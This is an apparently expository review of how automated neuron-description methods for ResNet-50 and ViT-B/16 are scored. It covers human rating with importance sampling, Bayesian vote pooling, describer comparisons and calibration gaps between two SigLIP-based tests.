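*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared five describers on 200 neurons, using paid raters to label images from each neuron's whole range of activations. The describers' average correlations were between 0.10 and 0.21, and the two that rely on language models did no better than the simpler ones. The study is strict about the range of activations and the choice of score, but it isn't a held-out test because the raters' images came from the same set that the describers had used.

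### Choosing which images to rate

In each task, a rater sees one description and 15 images, and selects the images that show the concept, without having to judge whether the description suits the neuron. The team computes the correlation between the raters' answers and the neuron's activations. This score passed both label checks of Oikarinen and colleagues.

A task costs six cents, or 0.4 cents per image. Collecting three ratings for each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would cost $600 per label. Rating a small random sample would be much cheaper but would often miss rare concepts. If a concept appears in one image in 1,000, a random sample of 180 images has an 84% chance of containing no examples of it.

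The team instead used **importance sampling**, which favours the images that matter most to the result. Each image adds the product â · ĉ to the correlation, where â is the neuron's activation and ĉ is the presence of the concept, both shifted and scaled as in the simulation score. The ideal method would choose each image with a probability proportional to the size of this product. Nobody knows ĉ before the raters have seen the images, so the team used SigLIP's guess:

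q(x) = 0.8 · q_SigLIP(x) + 0.2 · p(x)

Here q(x) is the chance of drawing image x, q_SigLIP(x) is the ideal probability with SigLIP's guess in place of ĉ, and p(x) is the chance of drawing x under uniform sampling. Each rated image gets a weight of p(x)/q(x). An image that was ten times more likely than average to be drawn counts a tenth as much, so the oversampling doesn't inflate the score. Poor guesses from SigLIP make the estimate less precise, but it is still correct on average.

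The team simulated this with 180 images per neuron and no rating errors. For the half of neurons whose concepts SigLIP recognised best, random sampling gave an average error of 68% of the true correlation, and importance sampling reduced it to 9%. For concepts that SigLIP could barely recognise, the error was about 27% with either method.

### Combining noisy ratings

Rating errors lower the correlation most when the concept is rare. Suppose a neuron responds to exactly one image in 1,000 and its label is correct, but raters wrongly select 1% of the other images. They then make about ten wrong selections for every right one, and the correlation falls from 1 to about 0.30.

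In the team's tests on Mechanical Turk, raters made errors about 23% of the time. The study therefore collected three ratings per image and combined them with Bayes' rule:

odds that the concept is present = prior odds × (0.77 / 0.23)^(yes votes − no votes)

The prior odds are the odds one would assign before seeing any votes. The team tried both a prior of 5% for every image and SigLIP's estimate for each image. The table gives the formula's probability for several combinations of votes and priors.

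| Votes | Fixed prior, 5% | SigLIP estimate, 90% | SigLIP estimate, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| three yes | 66% | 99.7% | 3.6% |
| two yes, one no | 15% | 97% | 0.3% |
| one yes, two no | 1.5% | 73% | 0.03% |
| three no | 0.1% | 19% | 0.003% |

A simple majority vote would count the concept as present in the first two rows. With the fixed prior, the concept is still unlikely after two of three raters vote yes, which is sensible for a rare one. But a confident SigLIP estimate can outweigh three unanimous votes, so scores that use the SigLIP prior only partly reflect human judgement.

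To check the whole procedure, the team collected nine ratings for each of 600 images for ten ResNet-50 neurons and compared the results with ImageNet's labels. With the main study's 180 images and three raters, the estimated correlation was off by about 25% with the fixed prior and 20% with the SigLIP prior. SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per label with the fixed prior, more than the 540 collected in the main study.

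That result may overstate how well SigLIP performs, because the team chose ImageNet classes with little ambiguity for the check. Real descriptions were harder to rate. The team measured agreement between raters with Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.40 in the check, but only 0.27 for the ResNet-50 descriptions and 0.19 for the vision transformer descriptions. Three members of the team reached 0.77 on images from the check, so part of the disagreement comes from careless ratings.

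### Scores for five describers

The main study covered 100 random neurons in the last group of layers of ResNet-50 and 100 in a late layer of ViT-B/16. It cost $2.16 per label, or $2,160 for all 1,000 labels. Random sampling with majority votes would have cost an estimated $90,000.

The team used an automatic SigLIP test to choose the five describers. Network Dissection and MILAN scored lowest on both networks and were left out. Each describer could use only one concept per neuron, even Linear Explanations, which normally combines several.

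The table gives the average correlations. "Raters" means human ratings with the fixed prior, and "raters + SigLIP" means the same ratings with the SigLIP prior.

| Describer | ResNet-50: SigLIP test | ResNet-50: raters | ResNet-50: raters + SigLIP | ViT-B/16: SigLIP test | ViT-B/16: raters | ViT-B/16: raters + SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations (SigLIP) | 0.241 | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.297 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
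| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.185 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.134 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.150 | 0.056 | 0.126 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.105 | 0.069 | 0.090 |

With the SigLIP prior, the averages over both networks are 0.21 for Linear Explanations, 0.15 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.13 for INVERT, 0.11 for MAIA and 0.10 for Describe-and-Dissect. Oikarinen and colleagues presented an earlier version of the study, with fewer ratings per label, at a workshop in 2025. Its averages were 0.19 for Linear Explanations, 0.16 for CLIP-Dissect and about 0.12 for the other three.

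Linear Explanations' lead over CLIP-Dissect depends heavily on the SigLIP prior. With that prior, the lead is significant on both networks (p = 0.002 and 0.004). With the fixed prior, it is only 0.024 on ResNet-50 (p = 0.06) and 0.008 on ViT-B/16 (p = 0.43), and neither difference is statistically significant. Linear Explanations' lead over the other three describers is significant with either prior.

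There are two plausible reasons for this. The SigLIP prior may correct the raters' mistakes, which would help accurate labels the most, and it may also favour labels chosen using another SigLIP model. The second reason can't be the whole explanation, because MAIA's score on ViT-B/16 also more than doubled with the prior, and MAIA doesn't use SigLIP to choose its labels. A prior from SigLIP 2 gave very similar results, but SigLIP 2 is the successor to SigLIP and may well have similar biases, so a prior from an unrelated model would be a better check.

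Linear Explanations scored 0.377 on ResNet-50 in the SigLIP test when it could use several concepts. Limiting it to one concept removes about three quarters of its lead over CLIP-Dissect there, but only about a third on ViT-B/16. More concepts don't always help. Letting INVERT combine three raised its score from 0.187 to 0.234 on ResNet-50 but lowered it from 0.134 to 0.110 on ViT-B/16.

Some scores are low because no single concept describes the neuron well. One ResNet-50 neuron, for example, responds to both trains and invertebrates. None of the ResNet-50 neurons had a very high score. On ViT-B/16, several neurons had descriptions with correlations above 0.5, including one that seems to respond only to mountain goats.

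### Why the language-model describers didn't win

Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA can write much richer descriptions than a method that picks a word from a list, such as CLIP-Dissect. People who saw only a neuron's top images preferred Describe-and-Dissect's labels to CLIP-Dissect's by more than two to one. But when raters labelled images from the neuron's whole activation range, the two methods were level on ResNet-50, and CLIP-Dissect was ahead on ViT-B/16.

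*Beyond Top Activations* offers two explanations:

- **Labels that are too specific.** Both describers concentrate on strongly activating images, so their labels often leave out whatever activates the neuron more weakly.
- **Uneven quality.** Their best descriptions are very good, but they produce more bad ones. MAIA's "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature" was among the best labels for its neuron. For other neurons, MAIA returned "Undetermined Selectivity", which nobody can look for in a picture.

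Concentrating on the top images can't explain the results by itself, because CLIP-Dissect also chooses its word from the top 100 images and did at least as well. The difference may be that a single common word is less likely to include accidental details. "Yellow" covers more images than "yellow-themed flora and patterns", so it can still correctly describe a picture of a taxi that activates the neuron weakly.

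The raters may also have contributed. They weren't experts, and the team acknowledges that this could favour simple descriptions over ones that require specialist knowledge.

Newer language models might do better than those in the study, which ran MAIA with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o and Describe-and-Dissect with Llama 3.1 8B in place of GPT-3.5 Turbo. A stronger model would probably return fewer useless answers, but it would still write narrow labels if it were given only the images that activate a neuron most strongly. The team expects language-model describers to do better on features from sparse autoencoders, which are more likely to respond to a single thing.

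Describing all 2,048 neurons in the ResNet-50 layer would take MAIA about 255 hours on one graphics processor and Describe-and-Dissect about 55 hours, compared with about five minutes for CLIP-Dissect.

### How much of the score comes from reused images?

The final study, like the workshop version, uses the full ImageNet validation set both to produce the descriptions and to rate them, so the raters' images include those that Linear Explanations used.

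The effect on these scores is probably small. Suppose a neuron has nothing to describe, and its activations on its top 100 images are five standard deviations above its average. Suppose also that each of the 20,000 words CLIP-Dissect searches names a concept found in one image in 1,000. The best word would fit about three of the 100 images by luck. Over all 50,000 images, those three matches would give it a correlation of only about 0.01.

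Linear Explanations fits the whole range of activations, so it can gain a little more, about 0.02 by the earlier calculation. That is small compared with a score of 0.18 or 0.24, but larger than its 0.008 lead over CLIP-Dissect on ViT-B/16.

These are estimates. A direct measurement would be better, but no published study seems to have used the same metric to score the same neuron descriptions on both the images used to write them and held-out images from the same collection. The closest studies also change something else, such as the image collection or the metric.

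The random split described earlier would take little compute for CLIP-Dissect with the SigLIP correlation as the score on each half, since running SigLIP on all 50,000 images takes about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. With 2,048 neurons, the comparison could probably detect an average gap of a few thousandths. Repeating it with recall on the top 15 images would show whether reuse matters more for that score, as the earlier calculations suggest.

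*Beyond Top Activations* includes one test on new images. For each class in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Places365, it takes the ResNet-50 neuron whose description is closest in meaning to the class name and measures how well that neuron's activation separates images of the class from other images. The table gives the average AUC.

| Describer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.787 | 0.746 | 0.727 |
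| CLIP-Dissect | 0.763 | 0.727 | 0.726 |
| INVERT | 0.751 | 0.733 | 0.679 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.697 | 0.723 | 0.692 |

Linear Explanations comes first on all three collections, though by only 0.001 on Places365. This supports its lead without using SigLIP as a judge. However, the test uses only the descriptions that best match a class name. It also has no equivalent score on the original images, so it can't show how much the descriptions' scores drop on new images.

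### Why 0.95 and 0.19 aren't on one scale

CLIP-Dissect's labels for ResNet-50 scored an AUC of 0.95 in CoSy's benchmark and a correlation of 0.19 in the SigLIP test. These scores can't be compared directly because correlation, unlike AUC, depends on how common the concept is.

Suppose a neuron's activations follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and images of the described concept have an average that is d higher. If the concept appears in a fraction γ of images, then

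AUC = Φ(d / √2)

correlation = d√(γ(1 − γ)) / √(1 + d²γ(1 − γ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.95 requires d to be about 2.33. The correlation then depends only on γ.

| Share of images with the concept | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| 0.7% | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.07 |

A label for a concept in seven images out of 1,000 would therefore get these same two scores even if the label were correct and the images were neither reused nor changed. The two averages also come from different neurons, and CoSy used generated pictures while the SigLIP test used photographs. The difference between the scores therefore doesn't show how much the labels overfit, though this doesn't mean that CLIP-Dissect's labels are all correct.

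Human ratings of top images can't be converted into a correlation, because the SigLIP test differs from them in its images, range of activations, question and judge.

### Two SigLIP tests that disagree

Two scores with the same name may not be comparable. Zaigrajew and colleagues also used SigLIP to compute correlations for ResNet-50 neurons, but CLIP-Dissect scored 0.033 instead of 0.190.

| Describer | *Beyond Top Activations* | *LINE* |
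|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.033 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.048 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.066 |

The order is also reversed. Describe-and-Dissect has the lowest score of the three in one test and the highest in the other.

As described, the two tests are nearly the same. Both use the same large SigLIP model, average a neuron's activation map in the last group of layers, and take their images from ImageNet's validation set. Zaigrajew and colleagues use all 50,000 images, while the other team uses 10,000.

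Several explanations are too weak to account for the gap:

- **Choice of neurons.** Zaigrajew and colleagues tested 100 neurons instead of all 2,048, but CLIP-Dissect's average has a standard error of only about 0.005.
- **Number of images.** Using more images from the same set makes a correlation more precise but shouldn't divide it by six.
- **Word lists.** Zaigrajew and colleagues limited CLIP-Dissect to 20,000 common words, which may have cost it some accurate labels. But INVERT could use all of ImageNet's class names, which SigLIP should recognise easily, and its score was still only about a quarter of the one in the other test.

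The most likely cause is calibration. Oikarinen and Weng's original test calibrates SigLIP's probabilities with two constants. *LINE* describes its score as a correlation with SigLIP's label–image similarities, and the method description in its appendix doesn't mention the constants. But it cites the original paper as the model for its test, so the team may still have used them.

Leaving out the constants could easily have an effect this large. In the earlier example of a neuron that detects a class found in one image in 1,000, a perfect simulator gave the correct label a correlation of 0.30. Suppose the simulator instead returns raw similarities, and concept images score five standard deviations above the rest. SigLIP still separates the two groups almost perfectly, but its scores also vary among the 999 images without the concept. If that variation is unrelated to the neuron, the correlation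 falls to about 0.05.

Raw similarities might also explain the change in order. They give a label some credit for images that only loosely resemble it, which could help a descriptive phrase more than a single word. This is a guess, and other differences could contribute. For example, several trained versions of ResNet-50 exist, and their neurons may differ.

LINE's correlation of 0.081 on ResNet-50 can't yet be compared with the 0.241 of Linear Explanations, because it is unknown how much of the gap comes from calibration. Scoring one set of labels with and without the calibration constants would show this. Neither study tested the other's leading method, so it is also unknown which would do better in a common test.

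The human ratings don't clearly support either order. With the fixed prior, CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and Describe-and-Dissect scored 0.102, 0.098 and 0.101 on ResNet-50, with standard errors of about 0.01. With the SigLIP prior, Describe-and-Dissect scored lower than the other two, but that result depends partly on the same family of models that the automatic tests use.
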